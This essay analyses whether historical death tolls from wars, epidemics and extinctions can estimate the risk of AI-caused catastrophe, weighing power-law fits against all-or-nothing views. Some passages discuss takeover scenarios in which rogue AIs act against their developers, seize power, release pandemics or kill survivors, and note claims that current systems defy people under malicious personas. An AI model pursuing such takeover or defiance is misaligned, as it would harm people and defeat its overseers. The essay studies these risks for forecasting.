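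Their data also include worse events than the war record does. By their estimates, the Black Death killed 137.5 million of the 392 million people then alive, or 35%. Extinction would kill only about three times that fraction. Braumoeller's curve has to extend by a factor of nearly 500 to reach extinction, because his data cover battle deaths and start in 1816.

In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), the physicist Álvaro Corral reanalysed the same epidemics and disputed the inference. He fitted a lognormal to all 72 events, then simulated sets of 72 epidemics from it. These sets passed the diagnostic tests that Cirillo and Taleb had offered as evidence of a power law. The exceedance exponent also rose with the threshold, from 0.34 above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and past 1 for the largest epidemics. This rise is consistent with a lognormal but not with a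 true power law, whose exponent would stay roughly constant.

Corral also found that the stretching step makes almost no difference to the fit. It raises the Black Death, the largest toll in the data, only from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. The upper bound keeps the mean finite, but the tail that Cirillo and Taleb fit is in practice an ordinary power law.

His criticism of the data is harder to answer. The list contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, and it omits at least ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb had tested their result by deleting a few events at random and refitting the curve, but this cannot show how the missing events would have changed the result. They tested their war data in a similar way, so the objection applies there too, though they reasonably argue that historians are unlikely to have missed a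 war with a million deaths.

Corral's power law gives an epidemic that has killed 1,000 people about a 1 in 120 chance of reaching 7.7 billion deaths, while his lognormal gives it about 1 in 2,700. Even the lower figure is not very reassuring, because the list averages one epidemic every ten years between 1485 and 2000. At that rate, the lognormal implies an epidemic of that size about every 27,000 years, and epidemics probably start more often than the incomplete record shows. Corral warned that lognormal risks can be enormous, and calculated that an epidemic that has killed a million people would, on average, end with 109 million deaths.

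Corral also thought a power law plausible in theory. Large outbreaks provoke countermeasures, which push the average number of people each patient infects down towards one. In a simple model where that number stays at exactly one, outbreak sizes have a power-law tail with an exceedance exponent of 0.5. He called this account highly idealised, and it doesn't strengthen the statistical evidence, but it is a reason to take the heavier curve seriously that doesn't depend on a fit to 72 events.

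Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied four centuries of epidemics and allowed for changes in their frequency over time. They estimate that a pandemic killing most of humanity would now occur on average at least once every 12,000 years, even if a vaccine or treatment took only a year to develop. This is a yearly chance of at least about 0.008%, close to Clare's figure for war. The most extreme epidemic in their data, the influenza of 1918–1920, killed a few per cent of humanity, so this estimate also extrapolates far beyond the observed data. They add that the yearly risk of extreme epidemics could rise as much as threefold in the coming decades, as environmental change brings more animal diseases into contact with people.

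### Steinhardt's count of catastrophes

Steinhardt avoided most of these problems by stopping at a death fraction of 10%. His *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* combines Wikipedia's lists of five kinds of catastrophe and keeps the 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of the world population: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters.

He took his base rate from the events that killed at least 1% of humanity in under a decade. Eleven have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Among the larger events, he found that frequency falls roughly as 1/r, where r is the fraction of humanity killed, so an event ten times as deadly is ten times as rare. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity would then have a probability of 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

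Steinhardt's 1/r rule corresponds to an exceedance exponent of 1, a thinner tail than most of the studies of wars and disasters found. With an exponent of 0.6, the yearly chance of a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity would be 0.5% instead of 0.2%. The rule also predicts that events killing at least 0.1% of humanity should happen about every five years, but the lists contain one every 12 or 13. Steinhardt suggests that either the lists miss many smaller events or the true distribution is lognormal.

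The base rate may be too high for the present. Eight of the 17 events in Steinhardt's full list of fast catastrophes were famines, and the last major famine ended in 1961. He thinks better food production and storage have probably made famines permanently rarer. If so, nearly half of the events on the list are of a kind that is now less likely. He is less confident that the decline in major wars will last.

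Even so, Steinhardt's 5% is the best-supported number in this group. It requires a much shorter extrapolation than Clare's, and moderate changes to the curve or the list of events change it by a factor of two or three. Extending the same rule to the whole population would give 0.02% a year, slightly above Clare's estimate for war, but Steinhardt did not extend it that far.

### Extinctions of other species

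Steinhardt's second reference class is the extinction of other species. His background rate is close to the one Grilo used for mammals, about one extinction per species per million years, with bursts two to ten times higher. He focused on the period from 50,000 to 10,000 years ago, when about 34% of mammal species disappeared, compared with the 4% expected at the background rate. Humans probably caused most of the losses in Australia and on islands, while climate change played a larger role in Eurasia.

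He was most interested in why such extinctions are rare. Prey usually evolve defences as predators improve, and a predator that eats too much of its prey starves before it can wipe the prey out. A predator can escape both limits if its prey have never encountered it and it can live on several kinds of food. Humans met both conditions, and they also coordinated their hunting and used tools. African mammals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, and fewer of them died out.

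The numbers from this class are much less alarming than the mechanism. A loss of 34% of species over 40,000 years is about one in 100,000 per species per year, around a twelfth of Clare's figure for war. But an average over all mammals is a poor guide to the risk for a species that meets a new and unusually capable competitor, since the losses were heaviest among large animals and in places that humans reached late. The figure most relevant to AI would be how often a more intelligent species drives a less intelligent one to extinction. Steinhardt looked for a study that measured this and found none. The closest study reported that more intelligent mammals had been less likely to die out.

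### From shared causes to a risk from AI

Steinhardt connected these records to AI by asking what past catastrophes had in common. Something that kills people all over the world must either start at that scale, as a change in climate does, or be able to spread. Pathogens and invasive species spread by copying themselves, and armies and empires spread by coordinating large groups of people. AI could do both. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and people have no evolved defences against it. Developers could probably also train it to coordinate in far larger groups than humans can. Steinhardt also thought that AI systems might seek power and that job losses could cause political unrest.

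On this basis he expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% base rate, for a total of 15% over 25 years. He got the 5% by counting events, but the 10% is a personal judgment that he promised to justify in a later essay. The added risk is about 0.4% a year, which would make AI twice as dangerous as war, famine, disease and natural disasters have been together.

Steinhardt himself raised the main counterargument, which is that people have introduced many technologies and none has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale. He considered this a reason to lower the estimate for AI, but a weak one, because almost no other technology copies itself, adapts and coordinates.

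Nobody has measured how much those properties raise the odds of a catastrophe, but a rough calculation shows how much they would have to for the risk to reach 10%. Suppose 100 major technologies have appeared without causing a catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives the next one a probability of 1/102, or about 1%. To reach 10%, AI's special properties would have to multiply the odds by about 11, or by about 111 if the right number of past technologies is 1,000.

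Steinhardt's method can't supply it either, because he looked for common features only among events that became catastrophes. Most pathogens copy themselves but never kill even 0.1% of humanity, and most organised groups never start a major war. Self-replication and coordination may therefore be close to necessary for a worldwide disaster but poor predictors of one. To learn how much they raise the risk, Steinhardt would also need to count the harmless cases. His account of predators is better evidence in this respect, since it explains why most of them do not wipe out their prey.

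Technology may have a worse safety record than Steinhardt suggests. Ocean-going ships brought the Americas the diseases that caused the two deadliest years in Grilo's epidemic data. Steinhardt stresses that most catastrophes have several causes, and by that standard ships were one cause of these epidemics. Counting indirect causes would weaken the argument that technology has been safe. It would also matter for AI, which he expects to make engineered pathogens and mass surveillance easier. He notes that adding those effects to the total may count some risks twice, because the base rate already includes disease and political repression.

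Steinhardt's study of extinctions also suggests that a species can wipe out another only if it does not depend on its victim to reproduce, a condition AI does not clearly meet. AI systems run on chips, electricity and data centres that people build and maintain, so a system that killed everyone today would soon stop working. This protection would disappear if machines could do that work themselves. It is also much weaker against a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, the outcome he was forecasting, because the survivors could keep the power stations running.

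## The view that advanced AI does not follow the historical pattern

Steinhardt added AI to a list of familiar disasters, but other writers think advanced AI has a different distribution of death tolls. Michael Dickens made this argument in a comment on *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, his review of AI safety charities. On the model he considers most likely, a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people at almost everything) kills either everyone or nobody. If he is right, the frequency of disasters that kill a thousand or a million people is a poor guide to the chance of one that kills all eight billion.

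In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin holds a softer version of this view. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, and an 8% chance of a toll in between. Under a power law with an exceedance exponent of 0.6, which is typical of wars, a toll above 1% of humanity but short of extinction is about 15 times as likely as extinction. Under Levin's estimates, a toll in between is about a quarter as likely as extinction or captivity.

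### Why intermediate death tolls might be rare

A simple model shows how war death tolls could follow a power law. Suppose a war's death toll doubles with each round of fighting, and the war has a one-in-three chance of ending before each new round. The chance that the toll doubles at least n times is (2/3)^n, so death tolls follow a power law with an exceedance exponent of about 0.58. Very large wars are possible but rare, since escalation can always continue but the war may end before each new round.

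Real wars can stop for several independent reasons. Clauset and colleagues point to the political and logistical difficulty of building new military capacity year after year. The conflict researchers Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky proposed two more: public pressure for peace grows as a war draws in more of the population, and an enormous war becomes too complex to manage. Clare and a co-author discuss both in *How bad could a war get* but do not find either fully convincing.

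If wars could no longer stop once they had killed 1% of humanity, every war that got that far would kill everyone. Extinction would then be about 15 times as likely as the power law implies, even though smaller wars would still follow it.

People who expect AI to depart from the historical pattern think a sufficiently capable agent would not face the usual limits on death tolls. An AI system, or many copies working together, would not need a willing public or reliable allies, and it could plan around obstacles that would halt an epidemic. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days*, argues that humanity could probably recover even from a shock that killed the vast majority of people. But an AI whose goals conflicted with human survival might deliberately target the survivors.

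Levin also expects people to fight back, so that either they defeat the AI early or it exterminates them to remove the threat, with few stable outcomes in between. He compares this to defences that hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. These examples support the claim that deaths can rise suddenly, but not that they would reach 100%, since pandemics and genocides have usually left many survivors.

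His other comparison is with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around 35% or 50% of the passengers. But everyone on a plane goes through the same crash, whereas eight billion people live in very different places. The comparison therefore fits harms that reach everyone at once, such as a change to the atmosphere, better than attacks that must succeed country by country.

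The most common historical argument for this view is that more capable species have displaced less capable ones. Freitas Groff lists this as a possible reference class for AI. One reason to use it is that most arguments about superhuman AI concern intelligence or sudden gains in capability, so they should apply to intelligent species too. However, biological extinctions may have different causes, and the gap between two animal species may be unlike the gap between people and AI. The analogy also only partly supports the all-or-nothing claim, because many species that people displaced survive in smaller numbers.

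### A separate chance of losing everyone

A mixture model expresses the claim precisely. Let H(x) be the chance that familiar disasters kill at least a fraction x of humanity in a decade, and let q be the chance that AI kills everyone in that decade. If the two are independent, the chance of losing at least x is

P(x) = q + (1 − q) × H(x).

H(x) is large for small death tolls, so q hardly matters there, but for very large ones H(x) is close to zero and q accounts for almost all of the risk. The table uses H(x) from Steinhardt's rule, extended to extinction, and compares q = 0 with q = 6%.

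| Share of humanity killed in a decade | Historical tail only | With q = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 18% | 23% |
| At least 10% | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| Everyone | 0.2% | 6.2% |

With the historical tail alone, one in ten disasters that kill 10% of humanity goes on to kill everyone. Setting q to 6% raises that share to almost four in five.

Fitting a power law to smaller events cannot reveal the chance that an event kills everyone through a separate mechanism, because the standard formula for the exponent uses only the number of events and their sizes. If each of the 95 wars in Correlates of War had also carried a 1% chance of killing everyone in this way, there would still be a 38% chance that none of them did, and the data would then give Clauset the same density exponent of 1.53. That 1% is about 30 times the chance of eight billion deaths per war that his curve implies.

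The historical record contains even less information about q for AI. No past war or epidemic involved a superintelligent system, so there have been no trials, and the historical data are equally likely whether q is 0% or 50%. A long list of small AI accidents would not supply the missing trials if the systems that caused them could not have killed everyone.

Grilo made this kind of extrapolation for AI by fitting a power law to Metaculus forecasts of small AI catastrophes, and got a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction would cause human extinction before 2100. Dickens replied that even for someone with 99% confidence in that model, most of the estimated extinction risk would come from other models. If the remaining 1% went to a model with a 30% chance of extinction, which is Dickens's own overall guess for AI, the total would be about 0.3%, or 76 times Grilo's figure. The estimate therefore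 depends heavily on whether such a model can be ruled out, though the calculation does not justify the choice of 30%.

### The exchange between Dickens and Grilo

The 0.004% figure came up in an exchange on 20 November 2024, after Grilo asked Dickens how likely human extinction was over the next ten years. Dickens gave a 30% chance that AI causes extinction at some point and perhaps a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, and called these numbers off-the-cuff. Grilo multiplied them to get a 6% chance of extinction within ten years.

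Grilo then tested Dickens's 6% estimate of the probability of extinction against the sizes of wars. Power laws fitted to battle deaths had a mean "tail index" of 1.60, so he calculated that a death toll has a 0.1^1.60 chance, or 2.51%, of becoming ten times as large. Dickens's estimate would then imply that the probability of losing at least 10% of the population is 6% divided by 2.51%, or 239%. Because this exceeds 100%, Grilo concluded that the estimate did not fit the historical pattern.

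Grilo used the wrong exponent for this calculation, because 1.60 is a density exponent. It comes from *How bad could a war get*, which averages estimates from six papers and a book. That article defines the exponent by P(x) ∝ x^−α and notes that the average is infinite when α is below 2, which is the threshold for a density exponent. Grilo may have confused it with the exceedance exponent because he calls that one the "tail index" in his own work, including *Can a conflict cause human extinction*.

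The correct exceedance exponent is 0.60. A catastrophe that kills at least a given number of people then has a 0.1^0.60 chance, or about 25%, of killing at least ten times as many. Dickens's 6% estimate therefore implies about a 24% chance of losing at least 10% of the population. Published density exponents range from 1.35 to 1.74, which gives implied chances from 13% to 33%. These are all valid probabilities, so the exchange does not show that Dickens's estimate is incoherent.

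Even the corrected figure is far above Dickens's estimate. He put the chance that an AI catastrophe kills around 10% of people within ten years at about one in 1,000. He could imagine this happening if, for example, a country handed its nuclear arsenal to an autonomous AI that then bombed several cities. Grilo pointed out that the chance of losing at least 10% of people must include the chance of extinction, which makes Dickens's total slightly more than 6%. Under the power law, intermediate losses account for about 18 of the 24 percentage points, about 180 times Dickens's estimate of roughly 0.1 points.

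Grilo's objection becomes stronger at smaller death tolls. If the same power law held down to 0.1% of humanity, or eight million deaths, a 6% chance of extinction would imply almost four AI disasters of at least that size per decade. Nothing close to that has happened. This could mean that 6% is too high, that AI does not follow a power law like the one for wars, or that the dangerous systems do not exist yet, and the calculation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

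After the correction, Dickens's 6% estimate is compatible with an ordinary power law for wars, but not with the much steeper tail that Grilo prefers. If the exceedance exponent is above about 1.2, the estimate again implies a probability above 100% of a 10% loss. Dickens rejects the single curve, so neither power law constrains his estimate, but he then needs evidence for a separate component.

### Thresholds inside AI systems

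Perrier gives a toy mathematical model of how AI could produce its own heavy tail of losses. The AI system has a control parameter, c, which could stand for computing power, autonomy or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. Below a critical value, c₀, the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system moves to a harmful one. Because c fluctuates at random, the loss is zero with some probability and otherwise comes from the heavy tail. The tail's shape depends on the AI system, and the model uses no data from past wars or plagues.

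Under Perrier's main theorem, the chance of a very large loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold c₀, which would be close to the all-or-nothing view. But the theorem assumes that the extra distance past c₀ needed to produce a loss shrinks towards zero as the loss grows, and in Perrier's worked example that distance grows.

The example uses a standard form called a fold, in which the system's distance from the safe state grows with the square root of c − c₀. If the loss is the square of that distance, it is proportional to c − c₀. A system just past the threshold then does little harm, and a loss ten times as large requires going ten times as far past it. The losses have a heavy tail only if c already has one, so the example assumes the heavy tail it is meant to explain. It also allows many intermediate losses.

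The proof relies on a different case, where losses become infinite just above the threshold. This could produce a power-law tail even without large fluctuations in c. However, the system would then be most dangerous just above the threshold and safer further above it, which is an odd assumption if c is computing power. Perrier's model shows that AI could have its own distribution of harm, but it doesn't estimate how likely a system is to cross the threshold, and it gives little support for the idea that the middle of the distribution is empty.

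### Partial failures and survivors

If AI capabilities grow gradually, systems able to kill a billion people may exist before any that can kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt discusses takeovers in which AIs acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. Greenblatt suggests that failed attempts could kill many people along the way, especially if several rogue AIs exist and one benefits from releasing a pandemic. Weaker AIs might also need to kill more people to be confident of winning.

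Levin replies that the dangerous middle stage would be short. He notes that within a few decades of Hiroshima, people had the means to destroy a city centre tens of thousands of times over. But there was enough time in those decades for a nuclear war that killed part of humanity. Even a war fought with large arsenals could kill much of humanity without killing everyone. *How bad could a war get* reports that Metaculus forecasters gave a 45% chance of more than four billion deaths if at least 1,000 nuclear weapons were detonated, while the forecast on a similar question was a 2% chance of extinction. Clare and his co-author thought the 45% was too high, but the gap still suggests that killing half of humanity is much easier than killing all of it.

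A successful takeover might not kill everyone either. Greenblatt guesses that it would kill about half of all people in expectation and cause extinction about 25% of the time. AIs with no interest in human survival would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial expansion, for instance by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use, so even a slight preference for doing so might be enough. Greenblatt estimates a chance of around 70% that the AIs would have such a preference and that it would be sufficient.

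In a comment on Hutchinson's essay, the philosopher William MacAskill estimated a chance of perhaps 80% or more that the human species survives past 2100 after losing power to AI. This lowers q, but it does not necessarily make intermediate death tolls more likely. Greenblatt's figures imply that takeovers without extinction kill about 35% of people on average, but that average could come from some takeovers that kill almost nobody and others that kill nearly everyone. Linch, commenting on the same essay, found death rates below 5% or above 95% more plausible than anything like 35%, even in a very violent takeover.

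Levin argues that AI may also be irrational, since current systems often defy people after slipping into a delusional or malicious persona. An AI in that state might try to kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests, so people would not be safe just because keeping them alive takes few resources. But an irrational AI would also be more likely to make mistakes and fail partway, which would again produce an intermediate death toll.

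### A component for every feared technology

Anyone can add a separate chance of extinction from a technology they fear to the tail of the historical distribution, and past death tolls will rarely be inconsistent with it. If someone in 1945 had given each of five technologies a 6% chance per decade of killing everyone, those estimates would have implied only about an 8% chance that humanity would survive the next eight decades. Humanity's survival is a good reason not to assign such estimates freely, although it doesn't refute any one of them.

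Grilo considered the possibility of "dragon kings", extreme events that are more common than the rest of the distribution suggests. He accepted that a power law would underestimate how often such events occur, but argued that the unseen part of the tail could just as easily fall off faster than a power law, so a power law remains a good starting point.

However, a separate component for AI could raise the estimate by more than a steeper tail could lower it. Clare's power-law estimate for war implies an extinction risk of about 0.12% per decade, so a steeper tail can lower it by at most 0.12 percentage points. A 10% chance that AI has a separate component with q = 6% would add 0.6 points. That 10% has to be justified separately, with evidence about what AI systems can do, what they try to do and whether people can stop them.

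## The view that history cannot supply a probability at all

Some writers think nobody can say how likely AI is to break from the historical pattern. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on any published probability of extinction from AI. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that no current estimate can provide one. A forecaster could justify a number with past cases, a theory of how the outcome comes about, or a record of accurate forecasts, and they think all three fail for AI.

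### How similar the past cases are

A forecast from past cases is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced them and the process behind the event being forecast. The match is close for car accidents. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is accurate enough to set premiums. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

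Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI would be very unlike anything in the past. Forecasters have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which they see as the main uncertainties.

This is a strong objection to estimating AI risk from a curve of war deaths. The risk of extinction through loss of control is the chance that people build superintelligence, times the chance that they then lose control of it, times the chance that everyone dies as a result. Past death tolls bear only on the last of these. They could still matter a great deal, because the product cannot be larger than any one of the three probabilities. If history showed that even a vastly superior enemy had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance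 of killing everyone, the total risk would also be below one in a thousand. But history does not show this, because people have never faced such an enemy.

### Why asteroids are different

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. The same physical process produces small and large impacts, so scientists can extrapolate from the energy and frequency of the thousands of small impacts they have observed to those of larger ones nobody has seen. They can also estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe, using data from nuclear weapons tests and a few physical assumptions to calculate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Neither step uses past deaths from asteroids, which is why Greenblatt's imagined curve of asteroid deaths would be so misleading.

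Forecasters have nothing equivalent for AI. They do not know whether small AI accidents and a loss of control over superintelligence come from the same process, or how capable a system would have to be to kill everyone. Some have estimated the computing power needed for human-level AI from the number of computations in a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates much shakier than the ones about asteroids, and even a correct estimate would not address loss of control.

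One reader of their essay pointed out another difference. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody will try to deflect one, then calculate how much deflection would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because people create the risk and companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of product development. So two forecasters who agree about the technology may give different estimates because they expect different amounts of safety work.

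### Extending a curve beyond its data

In May 2026 the blogger titotal surveyed the statistics of floods, wars, earthquakes, wildfires, terrorism and other hazards. Many follow a power law over only part of their range. The flow of the Elkhorn River in Nebraska roughly fits a power law with a density exponent of 2.1 for some floods, but the largest floods are rarer than that curve predicts. The power law must break down at some point, because no river could carry a trillion cubic metres of water a second.

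Two analyses of the same 118 wars between 1816 and 1980 also gave different density exponents, 1.4 and 1.8. A war at least a thousand times larger is about one-sixteenth as likely under the first exponent and one-250th as likely under the second. Much of this gap probably comes from the methods. The first analysis estimated slopes from five neighbouring points at a time, while the second used maximum likelihood, which titotal trusts more. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman also used maximum likelihood on nearly the same wars and got 1.7, so better statistics can narrow the range of exponents.

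The death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks fit a power law with a density exponent of 2.4 fairly well. When titotal extended that curve to the whole human population, it gave a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause human extinction within 50 years. The curve then extends more than six orders of magnitude beyond the deadliest attack on record, and titotal considers the result uninformative. The exponent also drifted between about 1.75 and 2.75 over the period the data covers. That range alone changes the probability by a factor of about three million when the curve is extended from the death toll of the September 11 attacks to eight billion.

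The statistician Cosma Shalizi had already criticised such extrapolations in *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012). He and his co-authors tested 24 quantities that other researchers had described as power laws, and found good evidence for a pure power law in only one, word frequency. For forest fires, solar flares and earthquakes, a power law was plausible only with a cut-off. Shalizi concluded that mega-disaster scenarios based on these curves lack empirical support. For those hazards, the evidence counts against high estimates in particular, but it does not show that death tolls from AI have a similar cut-off.

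### Why a track record may not help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does not justify trusting a forecaster's unexplained estimates of rare risks, because track records barely reveal overestimates. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Identifying the better forecaster with 95% confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, and about a trillion using the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

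Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, and luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score, or about 1,100 if every question had a true probability below 1%. A habit of exaggerating rare risks is therefore easier to detect than the example suggests. But a good record on other rare events would not show that someone was right about AI, and nobody could score a forecast of human extinction if it came true.

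Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Their argument about scoring is weaker. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that happens, so they say that uncertain forecasters should report the higher end of their range. Someone split evenly between one in a million and 1% would score best by reporting about 0.5%, but that is also the correct probability for someone with those beliefs, by the same averaging rule that Greenblatt applied to Grilo's curves.

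Ranking threats may also inflate risk estimates. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), titotal argues that when people estimate many risks badly and then rank them, the top estimate is probably too high. In a simulation of 100 threats, with typical errors of two orders of magnitude, the median overestimate for the top threat was a factor of 60,000. With typical errors of one order of magnitude, it would be roughly a hundred. The model also assumes that the true risks of different threats follow a power law, though titotal acknowledges that the evidence for power laws mostly comes from comparing events within one hazard, such as small and large earthquakes. The size of the proposed correction is therefore as uncertain as the estimates themselves.

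### Reporting ignorance separately

One response is to stop using a single number. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that a probability mixes randomness, such as the roll of a die, with ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its sides. He thinks ignorance dominates for AI catastrophe. He proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it will not (N), and their ignorance (I). He calls C the Belief in catastrophe, and C + I its Plausibility.

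Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Then C = 1/6, N = 2/6 and I = 3/6. Belief in rolling a star is 17%, because only one side definitely has a star. Plausibility is 67%, because four sides could have one. Someone who went only by the visible sides would give a probability of C/(C + N), or 33%.

Applying the method to AI shows how one probability can stand for very different opinions. An expert who gives a 25% chance of extinction might mean C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance. Another might mean C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, which gives the same 25% but a Plausibility of 99.7%. The distinction matters in practice because a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios.

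However, Lohn's formula for probability leaves out ignorance, so the second expert's 25% rests on only 0.4% of the total weight. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give 49.9% instead. Combining experts' estimates also requires a choice about ignorance. If two independent experts assign 15% and 20% of their weight to catastrophe and the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe, a standard method gives 4.2%. Lohn acknowledges that these methods can give strange results and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. His proposal makes disagreements clearer, but it does not establish how much risk a government should assume.

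### The case for using probabilities anyway

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that everyone makes claims about the future, and that numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible". She also argued that forecasts are useful for events without a clear reference class. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while news articles disagreed about whether it would happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that a unique event can be predictable, but those forecasters had weeks of relevant news and a deadline that would soon show whether they were right, while forecasters of AI extinction have much less information.

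Hickman's better argument is that numbers help people reason about new evidence, and a mistake in her own example illustrates it. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. After the attack, this person raises the extinction risk to one in a thousand. Under the rules of probability, an event with a 1% chance can raise that risk at most a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. Someone who would move to one in a thousand should have started at one in 100,000 or higher, an inconsistency that words such as "very unlikely" would have hidden.

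*Quantitative AI risk assessment* makes a similar argument from nuclear power. A 1975 study of reactor accidents drew intense criticism, and the US regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But because the study's assumptions were explicit, reviewers could challenge particular data and modelling choices. Similarly, Grilo's use of the wrong exponent in his exchange with Dickens is visible only because he showed his calculation.

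A government also has to decide what to do even without a reliable number. Suppose the money for a safety measure could save 1,000 lives if spent elsewhere, and the measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, the measure is worth its cost when the risk is above about one in 800,000. A government that rejects it because the risk is too small is assuming that the risk is below that threshold. It has to judge which side of the threshold the risk is on, but it doesn't need a precise estimate.

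The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs* that people who refuse to estimate something usually end up giving it no weight. A commenter answered that people can suspend judgment and decide on other grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor do something like this when they appeal to democratic legitimacy and recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates. This is a reasonable way to choose among cheap measures, but it is less helpful for expensive ones that are worthwhile only if the risk is high.

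### Whether the objection applies to low estimates too

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their doubts mainly to high estimates. They set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they place the burden of proof on people who use high estimates to justify restrictions. But where the burden of proof falls does not affect how likely extinction is. A reader asked how they could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if forecasts are so unreliable. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they say they have not tried to quantify probabilities, but they still argue that drastic interventions would make things much worse, which is also a forecast and needs as much evidence as a numerical one.

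The blogger Scott Alexander calls the step from "nobody can predict this" to "it will be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he notes that about a hundred major inventions have not killed humanity, which suggests a base rate near 0%. But more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which suggests a base rate near 100%. Choosing between these base rates requires an argument about AI. He goes too far when he says that complete uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50%. In the same essay, he rightly refuses to treat a hundred imagined outcomes as equally likely, because the answer would depend on how the possibilities are divided. Dividing them into "extinction" and "no extinction" is just as arbitrary. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* adds that people know enough about past technologies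 to start with an estimate well below 50%.

Chappell reaches a moderate figure by spreading his confidence over several ways of estimating the risk. In *X-risk agnosticism*, he considers 0.1% to 5% reasonable for a global existential catastrophe from any cause this century, though he calls the numbers basically made up. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) objects to giving bold claims a probability such as 1% without substantial evidence. He argues that countless bold claims about the future contradict each other, so most must have tiny probabilities. This argument works well against detailed predictions, but "AI kills everyone" covers many routes to the same outcome, so it is less clear that its probability should start out tiny. Chappell replied that neither side can treat its own starting point as the default.

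If history cannot supply a probability, it supports neither Grilo's guess of one in ten million nor Hubinger's figure above 10%. Much depends on the chance that AI breaks the historical pattern, as in Dickens's reply to Grilo. If that chance is 1% and the risk after a break is unknown, the total risk could be anywhere up to about 1%, which rules out Hubinger's figure but does not establish Grilo's. If the chance is 20%, Hubinger's figure is also possible. Confidence in the pattern should depend partly on how well it held through earlier changes in weapons and living conditions.

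## Whether new weapons and changed conditions make old data misleading

Extrapolating from past death tolls assumes stationarity, meaning that the process behind them stayed the same while the data accumulated and will stay the same until the forecast ends. Grilo points out that he estimates only the risk in the near future, so he does not need wars to follow the same rules for thousands of years. That deals with the second assumption but not the first. His longer series starts in 1400, and a war fought with crossbows helps predict next year's risk only if it came from roughly the same process as a war fought with missiles.

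### Frequency, tail and maximum

A process can change in how often events occur, how fast the tail falls, or how large an event can be. The table shows each change separately, starting from Clauset's curve for interstate wars, which has an exceedance exponent of 0.53.

| Change to the process | Expected wars per century above 1 million battle deaths | Chance per century of a war above 1 billion |
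|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 5.1% |
| Wars start half as often | 1.0 | 2.6% |
| Exceedance exponent rises to 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| No war can exceed 500 million deaths | 2.0 | 0 |

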